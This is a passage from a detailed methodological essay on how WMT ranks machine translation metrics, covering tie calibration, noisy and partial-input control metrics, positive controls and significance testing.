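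That is a strong argument for some kind of calibration. The dispute is over whether to choose the threshold on the same test set used to rank the metrics. According to Perrella and colleagues, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag knew that the best threshold varies between test sets, but argued that this did not make the comparison unfair. Every metric, after all, goes through the same procedure on the same data. There is also little risk of overfitting in the usual sense, since calibration fits a single number to many thousands of pairs.

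But calibration doesn't help every metric equally. If a continuous metric predicts too few ties, calibration can raise its threshold so that more pairs of different scores count as ties. It can't fix a discrete metric that predicts too many, because a threshold can't put equal scores in order.

### The noisy copies

To test whether this matters, Perrella and colleagues made copies of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe and added Gaussian noise to every score. The noise is N(0, 0.0001), which in the usual notation means an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. A typical minor error lowers an MQM score by a whole point, so the noise can turn −5 into −5.01 or −4.99 but is far too small to move it past −4 or −6. The noisy copy therefore ranks translations in the same order as the original metric, except that it breaks ties at random.

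The noise contains no information about the translations, so the noisy copy should not rank above the original.

The experiment also varied the share of human ties without changing the translations or the metrics. For Chinese to English, Perrella and colleagues randomly removed either tied or untied pairs from the test data to make 13 versions, with human ties making up from 0% to 68% of the pairs. They repeated the sampling with five random seeds, recalibrated twelve metrics (ten real ones and the two noisy copies) on each version, and averaged the results.

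With no human ties, the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM came second of the twelve, and GEMBA-MQM came second to last. Both noisy copies stayed well ahead of their originals when human ties were rare. As ties became more common, the gap closed until the copies and originals scored about the same.

Perrella and colleagues warn against taking this convergence as a sign that the measure is fair when ties are common. The noise is so small that the copies have only two useful settings, which either break all of the original's ties or restore them. The threshold of a metric that is continuous by design can be set anywhere. For the discrete metrics, the best threshold stayed at exactly 0 until human ties reached 39% of pairs, then moved in jumps. GEMBA-MQM's, for example, did not change between 56% and 68% ties, while the thresholds of the continuous metrics kept changing.

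Four of the five researchers had helped develop MaTESe, so they had some stake in the result. But anyone can repeat the experiment with a few lines of code, and the arithmetic below leads to the same conclusion.

### When a guess is worth more than a tie

Suppose a test set has ten pairs and humans tied none of them. A discrete metric orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and ties the other four. Its acc_eq is 5/10, or 0.5. Adding noise breaks the four ties at random and, on average, orders two of them correctly. The noisy copy therefore scores 0.7 on average, although the noise adds no information.

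If humans also tied some of those four pairs, breaking them costs something. With a threshold of zero, the copy loses a full point for every tie that humans shared (group B) and gains half a point, on average, for every tie that they did not share (group M). The expected change in acc_eq is

(M/2 − B) / number of pairs

This is positive when B is less than half of M, so noise helps when humans tied fewer than a third of the pairs that the metric tied.

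The next table continues the example. In each row, the metric still orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, but humans agree with a different number of its four ties. The last column shows the noisy copy's result at the better of its two settings.

| Ties that humans share | Original | Noisy copy, threshold zero | Noisy copy after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
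| 1 of 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

When humans agree with few of the original metric's ties, calibration leaves the noisy copy's threshold near zero and keeps the random guesses. When they agree with many, it raises the threshold just above the size of the noise, which restores the original's ties and its score. Calibration uses the human scores to pick whichever setting does better on this particular test set, an option the original lacks, so the calibrated copy never scores below the original.

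The one-third rule also explains Random-sysname's results. Guessing beat tying for Chinese to English, where humans tied 24% of pairs, but lost to it for Hebrew to English, where they tied 43%. By the same rule, adding noise to the source-only control would raise its acc_eq for Chinese to English from 0.240 to about 0.38.

A person who has to choose one of two translations can toss a coin when the metric gives a tie, and will then be right half the time. With coin tosses, the discrete metric in the example supports correct choices in 70% of cases, exactly like its noisy copy, but only the copy has an acc_eq of 70%. The difference in acc_eq therefore can't be defended by saying that a tie is useless to someone who has to choose.

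Giving half a point for ties that humans did not share would remove this effect. But a metric that tied every pair in the Chinese-to-English data would then score 0.62, so calibration would push metrics towards many more ties.

Noise tends to lower Kendall's tau, the measure that acc_eq replaced, for any metric that is right more often than wrong. In the example without human ties, the original metric's tau is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 10), or 0.52. The noisy copy has seven concordant and three discordant pairs on average, which gives (7 − 3) / √(10 × 10), or 0.40. On average, random guesses add as many wrong answers as right ones, so the numerator stays the same. The denominator grows because the metric now orders more pairs.

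The results Perrella and colleagues published for the real metrics fit this pattern. The two discrete metrics in the noise experiment, GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, both ranked lower by acc_eq than by Kendall's tau when each measure compared only translations of the same segment. The experiment had found acc_eq to be biased against such metrics. On the Chinese-to-English scores, GEMBA-MQM was first by Kendall's tau and seventh by acc_eq, while MaTESe dropped from fifth to 24th out of 35, just below chrF, a simple overlap metric. Ties may not account for all of this. For example, Kendall's tau is undefined for a segment in which a metric ties every translation, which happens more often with discrete metrics.

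It is harder to tell how much the bias affects a comparison such as the one between GEMBA-MQM and XCOMET-Ensemble. Continuous scores can reflect real, small differences in quality, and a metric deserves credit for that. The noisy copy shows only how much a metric can gain without detecting such differences. Comparing XCOMET-Ensemble with both the original and the noisy GEMBA-MQM would remove at least the part of its advantage that noise alone can produce.

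### Calibrating on other data

Perrella and colleagues doubted that choosing the threshold on one set of data and ranking the metrics on another would make the ranking fair. If the two sets had a similar share of human ties, continuous metrics would keep their advantage. If the shares were different, continuous metrics would be at a disadvantage, because their thresholds would be closely fitted to the wrong number of ties.

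They tested this by splitting the Chinese-to-English data, using 20% to choose the thresholds and 80% to rank the metrics. They then removed pairs from the smaller part to change its share of human ties, while the larger part stayed at 24%. Continuous metrics dropped in the ranking when the smaller part's share was far from 24%, even though the ranking data had not changed.

Real test sets can differ by this much. Humans tied 53% of the English–German pairs in 2022 and 23% in 2023, so thresholds from one year could be badly wrong for the next. Setting thresholds on part of the current year's data avoids that problem, but it restores continuous metrics' advantage and leaves fewer human scores for the ranking.

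Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear recommendation for how to calibrate fairly. On balance, they prefer to use separate data, because its share of ties at least won't be identical to the test set's.

They also suggest an approach they did not develop, which is to find out what differences in a metric's scores mean and fix in advance how small a difference counts as a tie. For example, if studies showed that people can't see any difference in quality between translations whose COMET scores are within 0.01 of each other, every ranking could treat those scores as tied. This would solve the problem with the noisy copies if the fixed range was wider than the noise, because the copies would get back all of the original's ties, with no option to break them. But someone would have to work out a suitable range for every metric, and the right one might depend on the language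 or the length of the text.

### Avoiding the threshold

Some later work avoids the problem by comparing only whole systems, where averaging makes ties rare. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) do this in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, which cites the evidence that tie calibration is unreliable and calls for more investigation. System-level comparison is sensible for ranking systems, but it can't show whether a metric gives the better of two translations of the same sentence a higher score.

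Another option is to discard the pairs that humans tied. *PEAR* (2026) did this to compare its metric with MT-Ranker, which always picks a winner. This is reasonable for a metric that can't predict ties, but it would be a bad test of GEMBA-MQM, whose noisy copy ranked nine places above it on data without human ties.

Deutsch has since developed Pairwise Difference Pearson with Colten Dilanni. It needs no threshold because it correlates differences between scores, so a tie is a difference of zero and is treated almost the same as a difference of 0.01. Dilanni and Deutsch criticise acc_eq for ignoring the size of differences, which means that a trivial error can count as much as a severe one if it changes which translation scores higher.

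This measure should also rank the noisy copies correctly, just below the original metric. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds 0.0002 to the variance of the metric's differences and, on average, doesn't change their covariance with the human differences, so the correlation falls very slightly.

Dilanni and Deutsch took the human scores, damaged them in several ways, and measured how far each ranking measure fell. Pairwise Difference Pearson and pooled Pearson held up better than acc_eq when random noise was added to every score, but worse when a single score was wildly wrong. This is because acc_eq depends only on the order of the scores, so one outlier can affect only the pairs that include it.

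Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, also use score differences, but to estimate how much human work a metric saves when researchers compare translation systems by combining a small number of human scores with a large number of automatic ones. For each pair of systems, their measure takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on every segment, correlates the two lists, and squares the result. It then averages over all pairs. A value of 0.4 means that the same precision takes about 40% fewer human scores.

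This measure also uses no threshold, and random noise would again tend to lower the result. But Gao and colleagues stress that it does not measure agreement with humans. Squaring removes the sign, so a metric that consistently preferred the worse translation could score well. This doesn't matter for their method, which uses the human scores to correct for it, but it makes the measure unsuitable for choosing a metric to use on its own.

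Calibrated acc_eq is still used at WMT and in new research. *TermJudge* (2026), for example, uses it to compare metrics for evaluating the translation of technical terms.

Developers of discrete metrics can also respond by making their scores less discrete. For *GEMBA-MQM V2*, Junczys-Dowmunt had GPT-4.1-mini evaluate each translation ten times and took a weighted average of the scores. In one example, the ten runs produced only four different scores (−6, −11, −50 and −55), and the weighted average was −8.5. Junczys-Dowmunt notes that combining runs reduces ties and makes the metric behave more like one trained to predict a continuous score. For English to German at WMT 2024, acc_eq rose from about 0.54 for single runs to 0.550.

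The extra 0.01 probably came from information in the repeated judgments, not from the random tie-breaking that helped the noisy copies. The source-only control scored 0.429 on the same data, so humans tied about 43% of all pairs, and they presumably tied at least that share of the pairs that GPT-4.1-mini tied. If so, random noise would not have helped, by the one-third rule. An easy way to check would be to add tiny noise to a single run and rank the result alongside the other metrics.

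## What must a control metric satisfy to count as evidence?

Adding noise to a metric takes a few lines of code, and training one on half its usual input isn't much harder. But a surprising rank for such a metric is only evidence against the ranking if there is no easy way to blame the control. Perrella and colleagues explain what each of their controls is for, without giving general rules for building one. Their practice, together with work on language models, epidemiology and laboratory science, suggests six conditions:

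1. The control's defect is certain from the way its builders made it.
2. Its builders state where it should rank before they run the ranking, ideally with a bound that they can derive.
3. It can exploit the flaw they suspect, which takes enough model capacity and the right training data.
4. It isolates one cause.
5. Its result depends on the data.
6. A positive control, which should rank high, runs beside it.

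Few published controls meet all six.

### A certain defect

A control metric's flaw must be evident from its design, without an experiment, and a poor reputation like BLEU's is not enough. The source-only control meets this condition because it never receives the translation, so it can't tell two translations of a segment apart. The condition is implicit in how Perrella and colleagues define their controls.

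We can be more certain about which inputs a control metric receives than about what can be inferred from them. "The surgeon removed the patient's piano" is fluent English, but a reader who has never seen the source can guess that it is mistranslated. The translation-only control may also detect such errors. Dilanni and Deutsch only hypothesise that it mainly captures errors of fluency and style, so calling it a fluency metric goes beyond what its construction guarantees.

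*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) defines an experimental control as a set of conditions that encodes an assumption from prior knowledge. A control metric encodes the assumption that the job requires whatever the builders removed, and that assumption is the first thing to check when the result is surprising.

### An expected rank, stated beforehand

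Bots and colleagues tell epidemiologists to decide in advance what would count as a null result and which way they expect a bias to push the results. Otherwise, they can too easily find an explanation for whatever happens.

Researchers who build control metrics state what they expect, though some expectations are vague. Perrella and colleagues expected a fair ranking to place the noisy copies level with their originals or below them, so a ranking clearly fails if it places a copy higher. They expected "lower positions" for the translation-only control, and Dilanni and Deutsch expected the best metrics to beat it clearly. That control came 11th of 26 on WMT 2024 data for English to German, by Pearson correlation grouped by segment, and readers can't tell from either expectation whether that is too high. They also can't check that an expectation came before the result when both appear in the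 same paper.

A derived bound avoids these problems, because anyone can redo the algebra. The ceiling on a source-only metric's pooled correlation is one example. Another applies to noisy copies. Suppose a metric's scores have variance v, and someone adds independent noise with variance s². On average, the noise doesn't change the covariance with the human scores, but it raises the standard deviation of the metric's scores from √v to √(v + s²). With enough data, the pooled Pearson correlation should therefore be close to

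new correlation = old correlation × √(v / (v + s²))

If the original metric's correlation is 0.60, adding noise with a third of the metric's variance should lower it to about 0.52, noise with the same variance to about 0.42, and noise with three times the variance to 0.30. The Pearson correlation follows this pattern automatically, so we would learn nothing new about it from the noisy copies. They would be a good test of other ranking measures, which should at least put the copies in the same order.

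### The ability to exploit the flaw

In epidemiology, a negative control should be outside the causal path under study but share the suspected bias, like broken hips in the flu vaccine example. For a control metric, the causal path is the comparison of a translation with its source. The shared bias is whatever real metrics can learn from features such as length and genre without making that comparison.

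Epidemiologists often neglect the second half of the rule, that the control should share the bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3%, or about eight, explained why it should. They also note that nobody can test this assumption directly. People who build control metrics have an advantage because they can give a control the same kind of network and training data as the real entrants.

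Hewitt and Liang (2019) show why this matters in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. To find out what a language model represents, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers for a word and predicts a property of that word, such as its part of speech. If the probe is accurate, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to assign them itself.

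To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang made up a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might be a preposition wherever it appeared. There is no grammar to find in such tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones is called its selectivity. These are their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

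| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A control with too little capacity makes the real result look better than it is. The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. If a researcher used the large network on the real tags but tested only the linear probe on the random tags, the gap would be 97.3 − 71.2, or 26.1 points, and memorisation would seem to explain fairly little. Testing the large network on both gives a gap of 4.5 points, because it can memorise random tags nearly as well as it predicts real ones.

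Hewitt and Liang also derive a ceiling for accuracy on the control task. A probe can't learn the random tag of a word that never appeared in training, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that did appear, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest. If 96% of the test words appeared in training and the probe got a quarter of the others right by chance, the ceiling would be 97%.

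Researchers still use selectivity. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that this task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. A probe that memorises badly might still learn the real task in some other way, so the control has to be able to use the particular shortcut that researchers suspect.

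A defect that seems certain by construction may not be, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows. Its own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the mistaken assumption that the model's representations can't help a probe predict random tags. They can help a good deal, because a probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the word's tag, and some representations make words easier to recognise.

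A control metric that uses only length is comparable to the mismatched linear probe, because even if it ranks low, large networks may still be benefiting from subtler shortcuts. The controls that Perrella and colleagues trained match the leading metrics more closely, with the same training objective and largely the same data. They mention this similarity only to explain why the controls and the leading metrics give similar scores, but Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that it should be a requirement. The match is still imperfect, since XCOMET-Ensemble's three networks could presumably learn more from a source text than the single network in the source-only control.

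### One cause at a time

The source-only control differs from COMET in both its input and its training, which finished with MQM scores. A noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM is a cleaner comparison because it has the same model, prompt and judgments as the original, so if the copy ranks higher, the noise must be the cause.

In *Ties Matter*, the paper that proposed acc_eq, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) had already built a perturbed control, though they didn't call it that. They sorted the continuous scores of Metric-X, one of the two best metrics at WMT 2022, into a small number of equally wide buckets and replaced each score with its bucket's number. This discards information, yet it greatly raised the metric's Kendall correlation grouped by segment.

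This happened because the average left out segments in which the metric tied every translation, where Kendall's correlation is undefined. Bucketing tends to produce equal scores where the translations are close in quality and therefore hard to rank. Suppose a metric's correlations in three segments are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and bucketing ties all the translations in the third. If the other two correlations stay the same, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.7 because the hardest segment is no longer counted.

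Even this copy changed both the scores and the set of segments in the average. Deutsch and colleagues found the cause because they also counted the remaining segments. Their result is the reverse of the noise experiment's, since a metric could gain under the old measure by adding ties and under its replacement by breaking them.

Trained controls can also isolate a cause if researchers design them in sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model recover the answer. Copying states from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting how early a state came.

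The paper therefore trained two control probes with the same architecture as the real one. For the first, all states at a given position shared one random label, so the probe could succeed only by recognising the position. For the second, the real labels were shuffled among the states at each position, which kept the advantage of early positions but broke any link between a particular state and its label. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, so position alone can't explain their success. The average margin was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, where a probe's score is the probability that it rates a random successful state above a random failed one, and guessing gives 0.5.

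The same idea would work for translation. A researcher could shuffle the human scores among the translations of each segment, then train a metric on them with the source, translation and reference as input. Shuffling would remove only the link between each translation and its own score, so the metric could learn little except which segments are hard. The source-only control learns much the same thing, but it also lacks the translation and the reference. Comparing the shuffled metric with a normally trained copy would avoid that complication, because both receive all three inputs.

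No design can rule out every other cause. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, point out that even with a perfect control, researchers can attribute the result to a particular bias only if that bias is the main one they suspect. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, note that two biases can cancel each other out, so that a control detects neither. Something similar happened in WMT's official average for 2023, where the source-only control's low acc_eq hid the reward from pooling.

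These warnings come from epidemiology. The idea that a control metric should isolate one cause is inferred from them and from how much easier the perturbed copies are to interpret.

### A result that the data can change

When scores are grouped by segment, the source-only and reference-only controls get zero on any data, and Perrella and colleagues say in a footnote that these zeros are expected. The zeros confirm that grouping removes differences between segments, but that already follows from the definition, and they would still appear if grouping by segment had some other serious flaw. Only the translation-only control tests the grouped measure, because its scores can vary within a segment. Dilanni and Deutsch make this observation about the three controls, and the general condition extends it.

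A source-only metric gets a correlation of zero only if organisers count undefined correlations as zero. Deutsch and colleagues considered this convention but noted that it would penalise a metric for tying a segment's translations when humans had tied them too. If organisers instead drop segments with undefined correlations, a source-only metric has no segments left and gets no result.

A control can meet this condition even if a bound on its result is derived in advance. The ceiling on a source-only metric's pooled correlation still leaves a wide range of possible results, so the 0.540 for Chinese to English was informative. A fixed result, like the source-only control's acc_eq, can also be a useful reference point, but finding it only requires counting the human ties, not training a network.

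### A control that should do well

If the human scores were pure noise, every metric would have a correlation near zero, including a source-only control. The control would do badly, as expected, even though the ranking was worthless. Only a low score from an evaluator that ought to do well would show the problem.

Laboratory scientists deal with this by running both kinds of control together. Hunter and colleagues describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make them more resistant to antibiotics. Some wells on each plate get no compound, to check that biofilm grows. Others get an antibiotic known to prevent it completely, to check that the experiment can detect success. If either control fails, the results for the new compounds may be unreliable. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical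 calibration*, a paper on comparing treatments for depression, also says that a gold standard for testing a method should include both kinds.

Bots and colleagues write that negative controls can be poor at detecting biases that pull results towards zero, and that positive controls may detect them better. Noise in the human scores causes this kind of bias, because it tends to lower every metric's correlation.

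In translation, the obvious positive control is another set of human scores. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, treated one set of MQM scores as the truth and entered other human scores for the same translations as though they came from metrics. They kept only segments for which the sets had no annotators in common, because an annotator who contributed to both sides of the comparison would inflate the agreement.

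Using human scores as a positive control also assumes that the annotators are good at their job. The additional MQM scores were consistently near the top only in the 2020 data. On the 2023 English-to-German data, three further sets of MQM scores ranked 5th, 6th and 14th by acc_eq. This may be partly because acc_eq favours continuous scores, whereas human scores are discrete. But the annotators may also have done poor work, and only 145 segments had scores from all of them.

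Proietti and colleagues found that the translation-only control ranked level with a human evaluator who used ESA at ordering whole systems, and above that evaluator by acc_eq. An evaluator without access to the source shouldn't match a person who has it. The result doesn't identify the cause, but they suspect that the test was too easy, with translations that differed only in small points of fluency.

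### What each kind of control can detect

Dilanni and Deutsch built another kind of control from the errors that human annotators had marked, with a separate metric for each MQM category. The punctuation metric, for example, would add up only the points for punctuation errors. Such a metric detects one type of error perfectly, at least by the annotators' standards, and no others.

Its pooled correlation is partly predictable. A translation's total is the points for one category plus the points for the rest. If the two parts are uncorrelated, the covariance between the category and the total is just the category's own variance. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

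correlation with the total = √(category's share of the total variance)

A category with 9% of the variance should therefore get a correlation of 0.3. But these metrics come from the same annotators' marks as the scores they are judged against, so they share those annotators' quirks and mistakes. Using separate groups of annotators for the metrics and the scores, as in the human comparison, would prevent this. Without separate groups, single-error metrics can be fairly compared with each other but not with COMET.

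| Control | Example | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random-sysname | Credit for guessing | Rewards for shortcuts in the text |
| Constant | The same score for every translation | Odd treatment of ties and undefined correlations | Nearly everything else, since its result is usually fixed in advance |
| Length-only | Character counts of source and translation | A reward for tracking length | Other shortcuts, such as genre |
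| Partial-input | Source-only control | A reward for any shortcut that its network can learn from that input | Which shortcut it was, and any that need the missing text |
| Perturbed | GEMBA-MQM with noise, Metric-X in buckets | A reward for one feature of the scores, such as having few ties | Flaws that help the original and the copy equally |
| Single-error-type | Points for punctuation only | How much weight a measure gives to each type of error | Shortcuts unrelated to the marked errors |

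Some of these work better in combination. For example, it is still unclear whether the source-only control relied mostly on source length. A small model trained on the same human scores, with only source length as input, would help to answer that. If its pooled correlation for Chinese to English came close to 0.540, length would be enough to explain the source-only control's high rank. If it fell far short, the larger network must have used other information in the source text.

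## What does a high or low rank for a flawed metric prove?

On pooled Chinese-to-English scores, the source-only control beat 28 of the competition's 32 metrics. Perrella and colleagues concluded that pooling rewards shortcuts, and the arithmetic of pooling supports that conclusion. The rank alone would not have been enough to establish it, because a control might do well for at least three other reasons. Its lead could be luck, it could be better at the job than its builders assumed, or the metrics it beat could be poor. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, so further checks can usually separate them.

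### What a rank number means

Luck is the easiest explanation to test, and WMT's ranks already partly account for it, since metrics share a rank when the organisers find no significant difference between them. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which relies on a permutation test from *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021).

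Suppose metric A's correlation with the human scores is 0.03 higher than metric B's. If the two metrics were equally good, it wouldn't matter which of them had produced which score. The organisers therefore swap scores between A and B at random, recompute both correlations and record the new gap. The two sets of scores have to be on the same scale for this to work. The organisers repeat the process up to 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the repetitions produce a gap of 0.03 or more, the original gap counts as significant.

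To assign ranks, the organisers start with the best metric and work down the list. Every metric gets rank 1 until they reach one that differs significantly from any metric already in that rank. That metric starts rank 2, and the process repeats. If metrics A, B and C score 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, and only the gap between A and C is significant, then A and B share rank 1 and C gets rank 2, even though B is not significantly better than C. So a control that ranks one place above COMET may not be significantly better than it.

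The organisers also test every pair of metrics for a significant difference. With 26 metrics, as in 2024, that makes 325 tests, and about 16 of them would look significant by chance even if all the metrics were equally good.

Several metrics can share a rank, so a metric's rank can improve even when more metrics correlate better than it does. On the English-to-German data, the translation-only control moved from 5th of 19 ranks with pooling to 4th of 11 with grouping by segment, but fell from 8th to 17th by correlation. With pooling, seven metrics filled the four ranks above it. With grouping by segment, thirteen metrics filled the three ranks above it, and three more in its own rank had higher correlations.

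The choice of statistic can also change a control's rank. At the system level, WMT used to measure the share of pairs of translation systems that a metric puts in the right order. With 12 systems there are 66 pairs, so only 67 scores are possible and metrics often tie. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* (2024) proposes a softer version that also considers how certain each ordering is, and finds that it produces more significant differences between metrics. A control could therefore drop from 4th to 7th under the new statistic without doing any worse. It is safer to report how many serious metrics significantly beat the control and how many the control significantly beats.

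A statistically significant difference can be small. For English to Spanish in 2024, all 26 metrics had an acc_eq between 0.680 and 0.689, yet the organisers sorted them into eight ranks.

The source-only control's result for Chinese to English can't be due to luck. It scored 0.091 higher than GEMBA-MQM over 17,655 translations and finished three ranks above it. The translation-only control's lead over COMET in the official average, 0.626 to 0.622, is much less secure. In a version of the official ranking with only this control added, Perrella and colleagues again describe the ranks as significance groups. But the ranks look more like plain positions, because no two of the 33 metrics share one, even though COMET and BLEURT have the same average to three decimal places.

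The permutation test also treats the control as fixed. Retraining the same network from a different random start would produce a slightly different control, so a narrow lead is worth checking with a few retrained copies as well as more test data.

### The control may be less flawed than it looks

The translation-only control can judge fluency, which is part of quality, and it deserves credit for any real errors it finds. Dilanni and Deutsch published the error points in each MQM category for English to German at WMT 2024. Of about 28,000 points, 34% were for fluency and style, such as bad grammar and awkward phrasing. Another 6% were for source-language words left in the translation, which annotators class as accuracy errors but someone reading only the German could spot.

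Fluency can also be a clue to accuracy. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) used WMT's MQM marks to score each translation separately for accuracy and fluency. The two scores correlated at 0.392 across the whole collection, but negatively within most individual segments. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship disappears or reverses when the data are split into groups. Hard texts presumably tend to get translations that are both clumsy and wrong, whereas a translator choosing between good versions of one sentence often has to give up some fluency to gain accuracy.

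One of their examples is "I issued you a refund of the book". The most fluent of three German translations lost 2 points for accuracy, the most accurate lost 2 for fluency, and one in between lost 1 in total. A perfect judge of fluency would choose the most fluent one, although the one in between was better overall.

Pooling therefore gives a fluency judge credit for accuracy errors that it can't detect, and grouping by segment removes much of that credit. This may partly explain why the translation-only control fell from 0.580 to 0.201 for Chinese to English. Researchers could test this by correlating the control's scores with accuracy points and fluency points separately, grouped by segment. If it did well only on fluency, its rank would reflect a legitimate but partial skill. If it also did well on accuracy, it would be detecting implausible content or using a shortcut, and testing it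 on fluent mistranslations such as "The train to Bonn leaves today" would help show which.

The source-only control has a real skill too. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) tested ways of predicting how hard a text is to translate, using WMT 2024 data and Kendall's correlation grouped by system:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Best possible result without knowing the translation or target language | 0.224 |
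| XCOMET, reading the source and the actual translations | 0.221 |
| Source-only control, retrained on more data | 0.182 |
| Source-only control, original | 0.175 |
| Text length | 0.121 |
| Language models asked to rate the difficulty (best result) | 0.104 |
| Random scores | 0.003 |

The original control got more than three quarters of the way to the best result possible with its inputs. Length alone did fairly well but didn't account for everything the control had learned. The paper also released two retrained versions as tools for finding texts hard enough to challenge current systems.

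A metric that Perrella and colleagues designed to be flawed turned out to be the best available predictor of difficulty. That doesn't justify the pooled ranking. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* grouped the scores by system to reward methods for recognising hard texts, and it warns that the same grouping would favour ordinary metrics that predict difficulty over those that judge translations.

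### The competitors may be weak

A flawed metric can also rank near the top because none of the other entries is much better. Adding a positive control tests for this. Dilanni and Deutsch took two further rounds of human MQM scores for the WMT 2023 translations and ranked them alongside the metrics. The table compares the pooled Pearson correlations of these human scores with those of the flawed metrics on the same test sets.

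| Evaluator | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, third round | 0.611 | 0.722 |
| Humans, second round | 0.572 | 0.656 |
| **Translation-only control** | 0.580 | 0.561 |
| **Source-only control** | 0.540 | 0.469 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.502 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.432 |

For Chinese to English, the translation-only control did slightly better than the second round of professional annotators, who could read both texts. The source-only control was only 0.032 behind the annotators. Weak metrics can't be the main reason for these results, since even a metric as good as a human annotator might not have ranked above the controls. When the scores are grouped by segment, the annotators score 0.403 and the translation-only control 0.201, which is closer to what one would expect.

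For English to German, both rounds of human scores are far ahead of the controls. Since it was possible to do much better than the source-only control and COMET didn't, weak competitors may explain more of the control's rank here. It's hard to say how much more, because pooling helps human annotators too. They find more errors in hard texts, so their scores also reflect difficulty.

Proietti and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which this check was no use because the human evaluators performed very poorly, probably due to low-quality annotation.

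### The measure may reward a shortcut

If a control's lead survives these checks, a shortcut is the most likely explanation. The most direct test is to remove the shortcut from the comparison and change as little else as possible. Grouping by segment removes difficulty as a shortcut. The source-only control then drops to zero automatically, but changes in the serious metrics' ranks, such as GEMBA-MQM's rise from 7th to 1st, are informative. To test length alone, a researcher could still compare translations of different texts, but only texts of similar length.

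The fault may lie in the human scores rather than the statistic. Because Freitag and colleagues add up a segment's error points, a 40-word text with two minor errors gets a worse score than a 10-word text with one, although it has half as many errors per word. Any measure that compares these totals across segments will reward metrics for tracking length. Dividing the points by the number of words and ranking the metrics again would show how much of a control's lead depends on length.

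Labels can be much more at fault than this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined benchmarks for identifying the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. Rules based only on a step's position, such as always choosing the last one, did well on some of them. The paper found that only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, had a decisive step that researchers could verify by replaying the run. In the rest, the "correct" answer was a convention, often just the point where the agent gave up. On the verified failures alone, the best position-based rule did about as well as guessing. A different statistic would not have fixed this, because the labels themselves could be predicted from position.

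Even clear evidence that a ranking rewards a shortcut does not show that the other metrics in it use that shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction for partial-input models in general, whose success shows that a cue exists but not that other models use it.

### What a low rank rules out

A control's low rank can rule out only those flaws in a measure that the control could have exploited. In natural language inference, hypothesis-only models had done suspiciously well, and researchers had also been treating the failure of such a model as a sign that a dataset was sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated the limit of this test in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by building datasets in which these models had to fail even though the answers were trivially easy to find.

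In one of them, they added a meaningless code word to each sentence. The premise got A, C or E, and the hypothesis got B, D or F. The combination gave away the answer:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | implies | neither | contradicts |
| **Premise has C** | contradicts | implies | neither |
| **Premise has E** | neither | contradicts | implies |

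Every row and every column contains each answer once, so the code word in the hypothesis or the premise alone gives a model no information about the answer. A model given both code words can look up the answer without using the meaning of either sentence. The two partial-input controls would therefore miss the flaw, even though any model given the full input could use it to get every answer right.

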